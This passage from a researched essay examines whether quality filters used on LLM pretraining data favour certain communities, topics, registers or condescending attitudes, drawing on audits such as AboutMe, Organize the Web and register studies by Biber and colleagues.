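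### From whose language to whose attitudes

None of these audits measured attitudes. Using them as evidence about attitudes requires assuming that filters favouring certain writers' language also favour those writers' attitudes.

The idea of a language ideology can make it seem easier than it is to infer the attitudes in selected texts from a filter's preference for one group's language. Ranking that language above another group's is condescending in a way, but the selected texts need not express condescension. A developer's snobbish belief about who writes well could lead them to select only courteous encyclopedia articles.

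Gururangan and colleagues mention one reason to expect a link. They cite research that viral media tend to provoke awe, anger or anxiety and to affirm group identities, and Reddit users chose the pages in OpenWebText by voting. Text that affirms one group might well express scorn for another. But the research concerns viral media in general, and nobody has checked whether it applies to the mainstream news stories that make up most of OpenWebText.

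The pronoun result comes closest, in the school newspaper audit, to measuring how writers address people. Of the three answers about cooking pasta in the mountains, the condescending one uses "you", the ironic one uses "our mountains", and the neutral one uses no first- or second-person pronoun. Taken alone, the 5-point penalty would therefore favour the neutral answer over both unpleasant ones.

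The penalty for first- and second-person pronouns would also apply to kind remarks addressed to the reader. The graduating pupil whose interview scored 0.001 told younger pupils, "You can do it, keep your head up", though the pronouns can explain only a little of that score. The analysis put first- and second-person pronouns into a single category, so it does not separate writers who talk about themselves from writers who address the reader. Third-person pronouns had no significant effect, so a filter like this might reduce condescension towards readers ("you") without reducing contempt for absent outsiders ("them"), but nobody has tested that.

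Even if favoured writers are more condescending, a preference for them may not change a corpus much. Suppose half the documents in a web pool come from favoured communities, and 3% of those documents are condescending, compared with 2% of the rest. The filter keeps 12% of the favoured communities' documents and 8% of the others, regardless of tone within each group. The condescending share then rises from 2.5% to 2.6%, an enrichment of 1.04. An enrichment of about 1.5 requires both gaps to be much wider, as when the filter keeps 18% of favoured documents and 2% of the others, and the condescension rates are 4% and 1%. The modest effects in the school newspaper audit look more like the first case, although a difference in scores does not directly give the difference in the share of documents kept.

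Removing AAL documents from a corpus could seriously affect how well a model understands AAL speakers, while hardly changing the corpus's general tone. If 2% of a corpus is condescending, and 0.18% is AAL with none of it condescending, removing every AAL document raises the condescending share from 2% to about 2.004%.

The inference is more convincing when it concerns attitudes towards a particular group. If AAL speakers' own writing is scarce, more of what a model can learn about them comes from other people's portrayals. Deas and colleagues found some sign of this in C4. Annotators judged 51% of the texts in which they recognised AAL features unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of those texts seemed to be machine-made, but some were company accounts borrowing AAL expressions for advertising, or forum posts that exaggerated the dialect.

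The annotators also judged whether each text could reinforce stereotypes. The instructions suggested looking for exaggerated or mocking use of AAL, so this judgment comes close to measuring contempt. They marked 24.5% of the AAL texts in C4 as stereotyping, but their agreement was no better than chance. The share marked as stereotyping was higher in the version made without the blocklist, so the blocklist seems to have removed some mockery along with a lot of AAL.

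A blocklist of words could still change the mix of hostile text in the training data. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* points out that people can express hatred without any listed word, through innuendo or small slights, and that rudeness can be friendly in the right company. A blocklist would therefore remove affectionate swearing between friends but keep polite sneering. Of the filters in these audits, it is the one that could most plausibly favour polite contempt, though it would do so by excluding obscenity and not by comparing text with high-status writing.

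The nearest evidence on quality filters themselves comes from Stranisci and Hardmeier, who rebuilt two such filters and checked how many sentences flagged by at least one of five harm filters survived each. With Wikipedia as the reference set, 90.5% of the flagged sentences survived, against 85% of all sentences. (The 90.5% is from the paper's table; its text gives 93.5% at one point.) With OpenWebText, which is built from pages linked on Reddit, the figures were 69.3% and 55%. The share of flagged text therefore rose by a factor of about 1.06 with the Wikipedia filter and 1.26 with the OpenWebText filter, so neither worked as a screen against hostile language.

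However, the flags are a crude measure of hostility. The most common matches from one word list included "slave" and "blacks", which appear in history books as well as in abuse, and those from another included "sex". A filter that favours news and history would keep many such sentences regardless of the writer's attitude. The five harm filters would probably also miss polite condescension like that in the pasta example.

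## The view that filters mainly remove noise and choose subject matter

Quality filters may respond mostly to clutter, length and subject matter, and social groups may fare differently because they publish different kinds of pages. This would be a less political explanation for the findings of the audits of dialect and social class. Nait Saada and colleagues at Apple support the claim about noise, advising developers that filtering is valuable mainly for "removing bad data at scale", not for picking out a small "golden" subset. *AboutMe* supports the claim about subject matter, as it found that some quality classifiers act like topic filters.

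### Clutter

Much of the web pool could be removed without losing anything useful. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CuraWeb*, started with 184.9 billion documents from twelve years of Common Crawl, and deleting exact copies left 41.4 billion. Su, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Nemotron-CC*, read samples from each quality tier of a scored corpus. Low-scoring documents tended to contain more noise and errors, and high-scoring ones were generally well written and well formatted.

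Clutter expresses no attitude towards the reader, so removing it raises the share of every attitude in the remaining text. Suppose a pool of 1,000 documents contains 500 product lists and menus, 20 condescending articles, 60 courteous ones and 420 with no particular tone. A filter that deletes only the lists and menus doubles the condescending share from 2% to 4%, an enrichment of 2. It also doubles the courteous share, from 6% to 12%, so it favours neither attitude. If the noise view is right, an audit should find that filtering enriches all attitudes equally.

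Deciding what counts as clutter is still partly a choice of subject matter. One common rule, which drops pages with too few alphabetic characters, removes garbled text, but the CuraWeb team found that it also removes pages full of formulas. With the standard thresholds, the usual set of rules would have kept only 32.6% of the team's documents. After the team loosened or deleted several rules and exempted mathematics, science and code, the rules kept 87.3%.

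The rules can also conflict with the classifiers. Su's team found that a standard set of rules, combined with a perplexity filter, removed 18% of the text that FineWeb-Edu's classifier rated as high quality.

### Whose websites the filters keep

For *AboutMe*, Li Lucy and colleagues collected 10.3 million English-language websites with an "About" page, where the owners describe themselves. They used this page to identify each site's topic (one of 50 groups formed from the words on the pages), its country, and whether it belonged to an individual or an organisation. For individuals, they also extracted occupations and other roles, such as "mother" or "atheist".

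The team then took one other page at random from each site and ran ten filters on it. Six were quality filters: four classifiers with different reference sets, a perplexity filter, and a set of rules that DeepMind published with its Gopher model. The other four checked whether the page was in English.

For the classifiers, the team simulated a strict filter that keeps only the top 10% of pages and a lenient one that drops only the bottom 10%. A classifier that ignored topic would keep about 10% of the pages in every topic under the strict filter and drop about 10% under the lenient one. The table gives the extremes for each classifier, using the strict filter for the "kept" columns and the lenient filter for the "dropped" columns.

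| Reference set | Topic kept most | Topic dropped most | Role kept most | Role dropped most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit-linked pages | News and media, 32% | Real estate, 20% | Game developers, 43% | Home inspectors, 31% |
| Wikipedia, Reddit-linked pages and books | News and media, 27% | Homes, 21% | Correspondents, 38% | Home inspectors, 33% |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | News and media, 28% | Blogs, 21% | Correspondents, 32% | Quilters, 25% |
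| Wikipedia | Research and universities, 26% | Cleaning and repair, 22% | Laureates, 35% | Wedding planners, 21% |

The Reddit-link classifier also kept 35% of data scientists' pages and 34% of software engineers', and dropped 26% of real estate agents' pages. Its results by topic were similar, with software among the topics it kept most and real estate the one it dropped most. Pages by people in favoured roles scored even higher when they contained more of the role's specialist vocabulary, as expected if the classifier were responding to subject matter.

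The roles in the table are the extremes among 780, so most differences were smaller. The size of the effect also depends on the cut-off. Under the strict cut-off, game developers' share of the text rose by a factor of 4.3. Under the lenient cut-off, home inspectors' share fell by only about 23%, even though no role lost a higher proportion of its pages to this classifier.

The Gopher rules also filtered some topics much more heavily than others. They removed 47% of pages from fashion sites but only 19% from law sites, most often because the pages were too short. In the heavily filtered topics, the team found lists of product names and specifications that had probably accompanied pictures. Social prejudice is not needed to explain why a text filter removes such pages.

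### Topic compared with social position

To compare the influences, Lucy's team ran a regression for each model-based filter, with scores measured in standard deviations. For the Reddit-link classifier, pages from news sites scored 0.77 above the baseline (pages from art sites) and pages from cleaning and repair firms scored 0.39 below the baseline, a gap of 1.16 between the two topics. Pages belonging to individuals scored 0.09 higher than those belonging to organisations, and the largest gap between continents was about 0.11. Each doubling of a page's length added 0.08, so a page sixteen times as long would gain 0.32.

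Under the strict cut-off, the Reddit-link classifier kept 14% of individuals' pages and 9% of organisations'. This surprised the team, who had expected organisations to do better because they can afford editors. Individuals also scored significantly higher than organisations within 86% of topics. Organisations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive. However, the classifier based on pages that Wikipedia cites favoured individuals in only 32% of topics, and under the lenient cut-off the Reddit-link classifier dropped 10% of each group. Still, the result for individuals is hard to reconcile with the idea that filters simply favour the polished writing of institutions.

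Social standing was weakly related to filter scores. The team matched 462 roles to survey ratings of occupational prestige and found that prestige had correlations of 0.17 to 0.23 with the scores of the four classifiers and the perplexity filter. Prestige therefore accounts for about 3% to 5% of the variation in scores between roles. Salary was not significantly related to any of the four classifiers' scores. These correlations do not adjust for topic, so prestige may matter only because people in prestigious roles write about subjects the filters favour.

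Topic was the strongest influence the team measured, but the regressions for the quality filters explained only 4% to 12% of the variation in scores, even with topic, region, length and type of owner all included. One reason is that the measure of topic is crude. It comes from the "About" page, but the filters scored a different page.

The Reddit-link classifier put 18% of pages from blog sites in its top tenth and 16% in its bottom tenth, so its scores must depend on something that differs from one blog page to another. That could be subject, length or layout, but it could also be tone, which the team did not measure.

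The sample also hardly includes forum regulars and Wikipedia editors, whose attitudes are at issue here. It covers only sites with an "About" page and takes one page from each, so a forum with millions of threads counts no more than a plumber's website.

### How much of a filter's benefit comes from topic

Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, tested the topic explanation by training models. They sorted web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials and news articles. They measured the mix of topics and formats in a filtered corpus, then built a second corpus with the same mix by drawing pages at random within each category. If the filter only selected topics and formats, models trained on the two corpora should perform equally well.

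The explanation fit FineWeb-Edu's filter well. Matching both topics and formats recovered 84% of the filter's average benchmark gain, while matching topics alone recovered 29%. For DCLM's filter, the figures were 35% and 9%, so most of its benefit came from which pages it chose within each category.

Wettig's team also measured perplexity on held-out text, which is higher when a model predicts the text less well. Perplexity was 12.1 without a quality filter, 14.7 with FineWeb-Edu's and 14.0 with DCLM's. The corpora matched to each filter's topics and formats gave 12.9 and 12.5, respectively. By this measure, topic and format account for about a third of the change that FineWeb-Edu's filter makes to the training text and about a fifth of the change from DCLM's. The rest could include differences in spelling, factual accuracy and difficulty, as well as finer differences of subject or attitude.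 The experiment does not separate these.

### Better benchmark scores without a closer match to the reference set

Nait Saada and colleagues found that filters often do not make the training text resemble their reference sets. People who worry about inherited attitudes usually assume that they do. The researchers trained small models of 350 million parameters on text selected with different reference sets, and varied how much of the pool each filter kept. As the filters became stricter, the models generally got better at ARC-Easy, a benchmark of school science questions.

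Moderate filtering made the models better at predicting the reference sets themselves, but strict filtering made them worse, except when ARC-Easy was the reference set. With two of the other sets, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the reference set worse than a model trained on the unfiltered pool did.

The explanation follows from how a classifier ranks documents. Let r(x) be the ratio that determines the score, p_ref(x) / p_pool(x), and suppose the filter keeps every document for which r(x) is at least some cut-off τ. If it keeps a fraction Z of the pool, the distribution of the kept text is:

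p_kept(x) = p_pool(x) / Z = p_ref(x) / (Z · r(x)) when r(x) ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise

The filter removes text that is typical of the reference set if that text is also common on the web. The text it keeps appears in proportion to its frequency in the pool, not in the reference set. In their plain-language summary for the ICML conference, Nait Saada and colleagues say that the filter unintentionally removes parts of the reference set it was meant to imitate.

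They checked this by dividing one reference set, KnowledgePile, into ten groups by classifier score. As filtering became stricter, models kept getting better at predicting text from the highest-scoring group and got much worse at predicting text from the lowest-scoring one. The highest-scoring group was also the most similar to the benchmark questions.

Imitating the reference set more closely did not help. When the team used a different method to match the distribution of OpenOrca, a collection of model-written answers, its models predicted OpenOrca better but did worse on the benchmark. The team also used a filter to build a reference set large enough to train on directly. A model trained on that set scored 50.1%, compared with 53.8% for a model trained on web text selected using that set.

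These results weaken the simplest version of the worry, that a filter copies all the manners of its reference set, but they do not rule out a more selective effect. Suppose that plain, courteous answers make up 5% of the reference set and 4% of the pool, while in-jokes about outsiders make up 1% of the reference set and 0.1% of the pool. The ratio of reference share to pool share is 1.25 for the courteous answers and 10 for the jokes. A filter with a cut-off ratio of 5 keeps the jokes and drops the courteous answers, even though the answers are five times as common in the reference set. If the filter keeps a tenth of the pool, the jokes rise from 0.1% to 1% of the text.

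The opposite is just as possible, because nobody has measured whether the distinctive part of a reference set such as ELI5 is ruder or kinder than the rest.

The Apple experiments also complicate the view that filters mainly remove noise. If a score measured freedom from noise, training on high-scoring text should help a model predict noisier text too. The team confirmed this for artificial noise by building collections with different proportions of documents whose words had been scrambled. Models trained on the less scrambled collections usually predicted the more scrambled ones better than models trained on the more scrambled ones did.

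Text sorted by classifier score showed no such pattern. In one comparison, documents with middling scores did better than both the bottom 30% and the top 5%. The team concluded that the score has more to do with similarity of style or subject. A filter may therefore mainly remove noise when it discards the lowest-scoring pages, but not when a strict cut-off keeps only the highest-scoring of many readable pages.

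### Preferences that nobody chose

Several filters favour features that their developers never intended to select. When Nait Saada's team used OpenOrca as the reference set, the classifier gave shorter documents higher scores, because OpenOrca's documents are shorter than most web pages. Selecting the OpenOrca examples by length did not remove the bias, which disappeared only when the team also chose negative examples of similar length from the web pool. In *AboutMe* and the school newspaper audit, by contrast, longer texts scored higher.

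Language can distort a classifier's scores in the same way. Ostendorff found that the median DCLM score was 0.29 for non-English websites and 0.0005 for English ones, although the classifier's reference set was English. This matters little for DCLM, which filtered an English pool, but could affect anyone who uses the classifier on multilingual text.

Quality filters can increase the share of leaked exam questions in training data. Godey and colleagues mixed 35 benchmark items with 99,965 ordinary web documents and had four classifiers rank them all. Fifteen items came from MMLU, which contains exam questions on many subjects, ten from GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, and ten from GPQA, which contains difficult science questions. DCLM's classifier ranked every MMLU and GSM8K item in its top 5%. Keeping only that 5% would raise the share of these items about twentyfold, and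 keeping the top 10%, DCLM's usual cut-off, would raise it tenfold.

Godey's team found exact matches for 24% of MMLU's questions in the training data for OLMo 2, compared with 1% for OLMo 1. OLMo 2's developers had used DCLM's classifier. Some of the matches are accidental, because a question such as "Which of the following statements is true?" could appear in unrelated text.

According to the team, DCLM's reference set probably led its classifier to favour a short question followed by a direct answer and brief reasoning, which is the format and tone of a benchmark item. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also ranked the items fairly high, but the team's own classifier, trained on broader criteria, did not. The test was small, and it used neatly formatted items as separate documents, whereas a leaked question on a real website would often have other text around it.

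If test questions leak into the training data, some of a filter's apparent benefit may come from helping models recognise the test. Su and colleagues doubt that this matters much for DCLM, because its makers found that MMLU scores rose after they removed suspected leaks.

The experiment is consistent with the view that filters respond to superficial features without any social judgment. But it also shows that a filter can increase the concentration of a rare kind of text tenfold or more because the text's style matches the reference set. A filter could favour an attitude in the same way, if the attitude is common in text written in that style.

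### Subjects come with communities

If filters only removed noise, two good ones should keep similar pages. Su and colleagues compared the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers on one Common Crawl snapshot. Between them, the classifiers rated 11.4 million documents as high quality, but they agreed on only 10.1% of these. The two classifiers' lists of the 1,000 websites with the most high-rated documents had only 368 sites in common.

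The two lists suggest that the classifiers favour different communities. FineWeb-Edu's leading sites included Britannica, the US National Institutes of Health and NASA. DCLM's included LiveJournal, a blogging site, and Fanfiction.net, where fans publish their own stories. Stack Exchange supplied 64,831 of DCLM's high-rated documents and 17,853 of FineWeb-Edu's. 4channel.org, part of the anonymous forum 4chan, appeared only on DCLM's list. The list doesn't show which threads the classifier chose, and they may have been harmless technical discussions.

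*Predictive Data Selection* (2025) likewise reports that DCLM's filter increased the share of Stack Exchange, Stack Overflow, Reddit and Physics Forums.

The main reply to the topic view is that selecting a subject also selects the communities that write about it. A classifier that scores physics questions highly will select pages from sites where people answer them, and those sites have their own regulars, rules and ways of treating newcomers. The developer may have wanted only the physics, but the answers come in whatever tone the regulars used. Ostendorff's finding that about half the variation in scores lies between websites fits this reply. He also found that the share of high-quality pages in a three-page sample from a site predicts the share in the rest of the site moderately well (rank correlation 0.53).

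Subject and identity are also hard to separate. In *AboutMe*, the Reddit-link classifier's strict cut-off kept 31% of pages by self-described hackers and 31% of pages by self-described atheists. Under the lenient cut-off, the Wikipedia classifier dropped 20% of pages by people who called themselves "momma" and 19% of pages by those who used "mommy". These differences change whose writing the corpus contains, even if they can also be described as preferences for software and religion over family life.

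Changes in topic alone are unlikely to alter a corpus's attitudes much. Under the Reddit-link classifier's strict cut-off, news sites rose from 1.4% to 4.5% of the pages in *AboutMe*, and software sites from 2.2% to 4.3%. Suppose that 6% of pages on those sites are condescending, compared with 2% everywhere else. The condescending share of the corpus then rises from 2.14% to 2.35%, or 1.10 times its original level. For it to reach 1.5 times that level, about 31% of the pages on news and software sites would have to be condescending.

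A filter with stronger topic preferences could produce a larger change in attitude. But if a filter produced a large change with shifts in topic like these, most of it would have to come from which pages the filter chose within each topic. The *AboutMe* regressions explain little of that choice, and DCLM's classifier gets most of its benchmark gain from it.

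## What registers filters keep and what a register says about attitude

Pages about the same subject, such as physics, can be encyclopedia articles, tutorials, forum threads or personal blogs. A filter that prefers some of these kinds of text, or registers, changes their mix in the training data. That could affect attitude, because people address their readers and pass judgment more often in some registers than in others. Linguists have measured such differences since the 1980s, and researchers have recently applied their methods to web pages and text written by models.

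### Counting features that occur together

The linguist Douglas Biber developed the standard method. Biber (2014), in *Multi-Dimensional analysis*, credits earlier linguists with the underlying idea that a single feature can mislead and that researchers should look for sets of features that occur together. For a book published in 1988, Biber wrote a program to count 67 features in texts from 15 written and 6 spoken registers. He then found the sets using factor analysis, a statistical technique that groups measurements that rise and fall together.

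Biber and Egbert (2024), in *Exploring Fictional Styles along Universal Dimensions of Register Variation*, summarise the results. The first "dimension" runs from involved text, which is personal and interactive, to informational text, which is dense with facts and precisely worded. Nearly every later study of this kind, including those of Korean, Somali and Spanish, has found a similar contrast.

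The following invented passage has features of both kinds:

> "I think it's a good question. Water boils at a lower temperature in the mountains, so you really have to cook the pasta longer."

| Feature | In the passage | Moves the score towards |
|---|---|---|
| First- and second-person pronouns | I, you | Involved |
| The pronoun "it" | it | Involved |
| Contractions | it's | Involved |
| Verbs of thinking and feeling | think | Involved |
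| Omitted "that" | I think (that) it's | Involved |
| Present-tense verbs | think, is, boils, have | Involved |
| Emphatic words | really | Involved |
| Nouns | question, water, temperature, mountains, pasta | Informational |
| Prepositions | at, in | Informational |
| Adjectives before a noun | good, lower | Informational |

Long words and a varied vocabulary also move the score towards the informational end. To score a text, a researcher calculates how many standard deviations each feature's rate is above or below the collection's average, then adds up the figures for the involved features and subtracts those for the informational ones. Two sentences are too few for a reliable score, but the calculation is the same for longer texts.

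In the 1988 study, face-to-face conversations had an average involvement score of about 35, and personal letters about 20. General fiction averaged just below zero, editorials about −10, and academic prose and news reports about −15. Register accounted for 84% of the variation in scores, so a text's register is a very good guide to how involved its language is.

It is a much poorer guide to how the writer treats people. If "good" in the passage becomes "daft", the writer insults the person who asked, but none of the counts changes, because both words are four-letter adjectives before a noun.

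### Stance towards a claim and attitude towards a person

Linguists also count markers of stance. *Styles of stance in English* (Biber, 1989) defines stance as the expression of attitudes, feelings, judgments or commitment "concerning the propositional content of a message". Stance in this sense is a writer's attitude to what they are saying, so it differs from condescension and contempt, which are attitudes to people.

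Biber (2004), in *Historical patterns for the grammatical marking of stance*, lists three main grammatical devices:

- modal verbs and similar expressions, such as "might", "must" and "have to"
- stance adverbials, such as "surprisingly", "obviously" and "in general"
- verbs, adjectives and nouns that introduce a clause, as in "it is strange that he went there"

All three together are much more common in conversation than in news or academic prose, so a filter that favours conversational pages will probably raise the number of stance markers in the training text. Some of these markers occur in condescending remarks, such as "You obviously haven't read the manual", but a count of adverbials does not distinguish that remark from "I obviously made a mistake", in which the writer is being modest.

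The pasta passage presents the same difficulty. "I think" and "have to" count as stance markers whether the writer calls the question "good" or "daft". The adjectives themselves don't count, because neither introduces a clause.

A register can use few grammatical markers of stance but many evaluative words, or the reverse. *Lexis and grammar as complementary discourse systems for expressing stance and evaluation*, by Biber, Egbert and Zhang, compares opinion blogs, reviews and pages that describe things for sale. Blogs and reviews used grammatical stance devices more than most web registers did, while sales pages used them considerably less. The pattern was reversed for evaluative vocabulary. A low count of grammatical markers is therefore weak evidence that a page is impartial, and even weaker evidence that its writer respects the reader.

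### Opinionated text can improve benchmark scores

Researchers first tried to classify the web by register using lists of the types they expected to find. According to *Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025), these lists missed much of what is online, and this changed in 2015, when linguists released a collection meant to represent the whole English-language web. The paper uses a scheme with nine main registers and 25 subregisters. A classifier can give a page several labels, or none if the page fits no category well.

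The labels are now available for very large collections. *propella-1* (2026) describes their use in HPLT 3.0, a multilingual web dataset, as the broadest so far. Myntti and colleagues used an earlier version of HPLT. They chose one with duplicates removed but little other cleaning, because cleaning rules might have removed more of some registers than of others.

The team trained a separate model on each main register, on two subregisters, and on pages labelled as both instructions and information. Each model had 1.71 billion parameters and trained on about 100 billion tokens, with some repetition where a register had too little text. The team then averaged the models' accuracy on nine benchmarks. This table gives the results for most of the models:

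| Training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pages that are both instructions and information | 46.5% |
| All registers in their natural proportions | 45.7% |
| Descriptions of a thing or person | 45.2% |
| Opinion | 44.7% |
| How-to instructions | 44.7% |
| Narrative (news and blogs) | 44.1% |
| Interactive discussion (mainly forums) | 43.1% |
| Spoken (interviews and speeches) | 42.2% |
| News alone | 41.8% |
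| Advertising and other persuasive information | 39.3% |

The opinion category includes reviews, opinion blogs and religious sermons. Myntti's team ranked it fourth and called the result surprising. News did poorly, although developers often treat it as a standard of quality.

Opinion also helped in mixtures. A model trained on equal parts of three instructional and descriptive categories averaged 46.6%, the same as a model trained on FineWeb. Adding opinion as a fourth equal part raised the average to 47.5%, the highest in the study. Adding narrative as well gave 47.2%, and adding interactive discussion to those five lowered the average to 46.4%. The amount of training text stayed the same, so each addition reduced the share of the other registers. Interactive discussion may therefore be harmful, or it may only be less useful than the text it replaced.

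The differences are small, and the team trained only one model on each dataset, so another random sample of pages could have changed the order of models with similar scores. The improvement from opinion is easier to believe because the individual benchmarks show a pattern. The opinion model did well on CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, and adding opinion to the mixture greatly improved accuracy there.

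The result is a reason to keep opinionated text for developers who choose data by benchmark scores, as Li and colleagues did for DCLM. None of the nine benchmarks measures attitude. The closest is Social IQa, which tests reasoning about social situations, but a model could learn to predict that an insult will hurt someone from either sympathetic or cruel accounts of insults. Myntti's team didn't separate courteous opinion pieces from scornful ones, so the improvement could have come from either or both. If scornful reviews improve benchmark scores as much as fair ones do, choosing data by those scores will not remove them.

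The same reasoning suggests that developers should remove forum threads. In practice, a filter that scores well on benchmarks can increase their share.

### Which formats the filters favour

Wettig and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of how quality filters change the mix of registers. Their 24 "formats" are close to registers, since they describe a page's style, purpose and place of publication. The team had a large Llama model label sample pages, trained a small classifier to reproduce the labels, and ran the classifier on 200 billion tokens of web text that had already gone through basic cleaning. They then compared the whole pool with the 30 billion tokens, or about 15%, that each filter scored highest.

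The table gives each format's share of the text, with its enrichment in brackets.

| Format | Web pool | FineWeb-Edu filter | DCLM filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% (0.7) | 26.0% (1.1) |
| Comment sections and discussion forums | 8.3% | 4.4% (0.5) | 12.4% (1.5) |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8% | 1.2% (1.5) | 2.6% (3.2) |
| Tutorials | 3.6% | 6.7% (1.9) | 5.1% (1.4) |
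| Knowledge articles | 3.6% | 15.2% (4.2) | 6.9% (1.9) |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% (3.6) | 4.9% (1.8) |
| Essays and other non-fiction | 6.6% | 13.7% (2.1) | 11.0% (1.7) |
| Creative writing | 1.9% | 1.3% (0.7) | 5.4% (2.9) |
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% (0.7) | 3.9% (0.4) |
| User reviews | 1.9% | 0.2% (0.1) | 1.2% (0.7) |
| Product pages | 11.5% | 4.1% (0.4) | 2.8% (0.2) |

The two filters have opposite effects on pages where people talk to each other or about themselves. Personal blogs, comment sections and question-and-answer forums together make up 32% of the pool. FineWeb-Edu's filter reduces their share to about 22%, and DCLM's raises it to 41%. This fits the way developers built the filters. FineWeb-Edu's relies on a rating prompt about educational value, which favours textbook-like pages, while half of DCLM's reference set came from a Reddit forum.

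FineWeb-Edu's filter favours knowledge articles most strongly. The labelling instructions describe these articles as "written in an objective and neutral style". The instructions also require a moderated platform or a reputable publisher, so a label could reflect a page's source more than its tone. Even so, the result is some evidence that the filter favours impersonal text, as the Wikipedia-style rewriting test also suggested.

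Both filters reduce the share of news articles. This doesn't necessarily contradict the audits in which filters favoured news sites and election coverage, because those audits used different filters and different units of analysis. A news site also publishes essays, interviews and comments, which are counted here as separate formats.

Wettig's team checked whether the format labels merely duplicated the topic labels. On a scale where 0 means that two sets of labels are independent and 1 means that each fully determines the other, topic and format scored about 0.10. A filter can therefore change the balance between tutorials and forum threads without changing the balance between physics and cookery. The labels contain some errors. Even on pages that the large model labelled with high confidence, the small classifier gave a different label about 8% of the time. The team also merged comment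 sections with discussion forums because the models often confused them, so the figures count arguments under news articles together with patient technical help.

A hypothetical example shows how much these changes could matter. If 5% of the text in the two kinds of forum and in personal blogs were condescending, compared with 1% of everything else, the web pool would be 2.3% condescending. If each filter changed only the mix of formats, FineWeb-Edu's would lower that share to 1.9% and DCLM's would raise it to 2.6%, giving enrichments of about 0.8 and 1.2. Whether the conversational formats are in fact more condescending would have to be measured separately, and if they are friendlier than the rest of the web, both effects are reversed.

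### What instruction tuning does to register

A model trained on many forum threads doesn't necessarily write like a forum regular. Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, used Biber's features to compare human writing with the writing of six models. They collected 12,000 English texts, including academic papers, news, fiction, blogs, speech and scripts, and took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each. They gave each model the first passage, asked it to continue in the same style, and compared the result with the second passage.

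Two of the models were base versions of Meta's Llama 3, which had only been pretrained. Two others were the same models after instruction tuning, a form of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests and answer questions. Each base model shared its pretraining with its tuned version, so differences between the two suggest an effect of the later training.

The base models used most features at rates close to human authors' rates, and the tuned models differed more. The tuned Llama models and OpenAI's GPT-4o used present participial clauses, as in "dances around the ring, evading" a punch, at two to five times the human rate. They used nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") at 1.5 to 2 times the human rate. Reinhart and colleagues describe the result as a dense, noun-heavy style that persists even when the prompt is informal speech. Larger models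 were no closer to human writing than smaller ones.

The comparison may favour base models, because continuing a text is what they do in pretraining. The developers have not published their full tuning methods, and Reinhart's team could not identify which part of the tuning caused the change. OpenAI has not released a base version of GPT-4o, so the before-and-after evidence comes only from Llama 3.

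More recent work has found similar differences:

- *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) tested seven instruction-tuned models on five registers. None matched the human distribution of linguistic features, even with up to three human examples to imitate.
- *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) found that tuned models used a narrower range of grammar and vocabulary than people or earlier base models.
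- *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that essays written with language models had about 50% fewer pronouns and 14% more nouns than essays by people.

Instruction tuning can therefore override much of the register a model learned in pretraining. A filter that adds forum text may have little effect on how often the finished assistant writes "I" or "you". Instruction tuning, like the pronoun penalty in the school newspaper audit, could also remove warmth as well as condescension.

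Reinhart and colleagues also found that the tuned models used certain obscenities less than a hundredth as often as human authors did. This comes closer to measuring manners than the grammatical counts do, but it covers only open rudeness.

### Respect and contempt in the same register

Informational prose can be as scornful as any forum post. Here is another invented comment on cooking in the mountains:

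> "Complaints about undercooked pasta are a reliable sign of visitors from the lowlands, whose grasp of elementary physics rarely survives the journey."

The sentence has eight nouns, four prepositions and no "I" or "you", so its grammar is typical of the informational end of Biber's scale. It could appear in a travel essay, and it insults a group of outsiders, not the reader. The friendly version of the earlier passage ("I think it's a good question") is much closer to the involved end. A filter that gave higher scores to informational grammar would tend to rate the insult above the friendly version.

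Similarly, in Biber's own results, religious texts averaged about −7 on the involved–informational scale and humorous texts about −8, though readers would hardly expect the same attitude from a sermon and a satirical column. Gracheva (2023) notes that linguists recognise substantial variation in language between texts in the same register, and even within a single text. For example, a forum answer may begin with a patient explanation and end with a joke about people who ask such questions.

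Register helps predict how often a text contains remarks that reveal attitude. Writers have many more chances to belittle someone directly in comment sections than in product specifications. The format figures are therefore useful for deciding where to look for condescension, but they cannot replace counting it.

It also matters which pages the filter keeps within a format. DCLM's filter increased the share of the corpus that comes from comment sections and discussion forums 1.5-fold. If it kept condescending pages from that format at two-thirds of the format's overall rate, those pages' share of the corpus would not change. If it kept them at twice the overall rate, their share would triple. Wettig's format figures are compatible with both outcomes.

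## Whether the favoured communities write with condescension, irony or contempt

To test whether Wikipedia, news and forum answers contain more condescension than the rest of the web pool, researchers have to measure how common it is in both. Several datasets of condescending language exist, but most were built to train detectors. Detectors need many examples, so the builders looked where they expected to find condescension, and it can be far more common in these datasets than in their sources.

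### Who writes for these sites

A quarter of US adults used Reddit in 2026, down one percentage point from the year before (Bonnett, 2026, *Americans Use YouTube More Than Any Other Social Media*). The number comes from Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Use of Social Media in 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,511 adults. The survey's overall margin of error is 1.8 points, so use of the site may not have fallen.

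In the previous year's survey, Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025* (2025), about 40% of college graduates used Reddit, compared with 28% of people with some college education and 15% of those with a high school education or less. Men, adults under 30 and people who lean towards the Democratic Party were also more likely than others to use it.

Older figures matter because forum archives still hold what people wrote years ago. Pew Research Center's *6% of Online Adults are reddit Users* (2013) reports that 15% of men aged 18 to 29 used Reddit, compared with 5% of women that age and 6% of online adults overall. Pew's undated table *Who uses YouTube, WhatsApp and Reddit* shows 23% of men and 12% of women using the site. Its overall figure of 18% matches Pew's figure for 2021.

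*Wikipedia at 25* (Seets, Lieb and Smith, 2026) reports that Wikipedia has more than 600,000 active users across all languages, 45% of whom contribute to the English edition. An active user is a person with an account who has made at least one edit in the past 30 days. Approved bots make nearly 40% of all edits, mostly routine ones such as fixing links. Wiki Education's *Wikipedia is missing people and perspectives* (2025) cites a survey by the foundation that hosts Wikipedia, in which 14% of editors worldwide identified as women.

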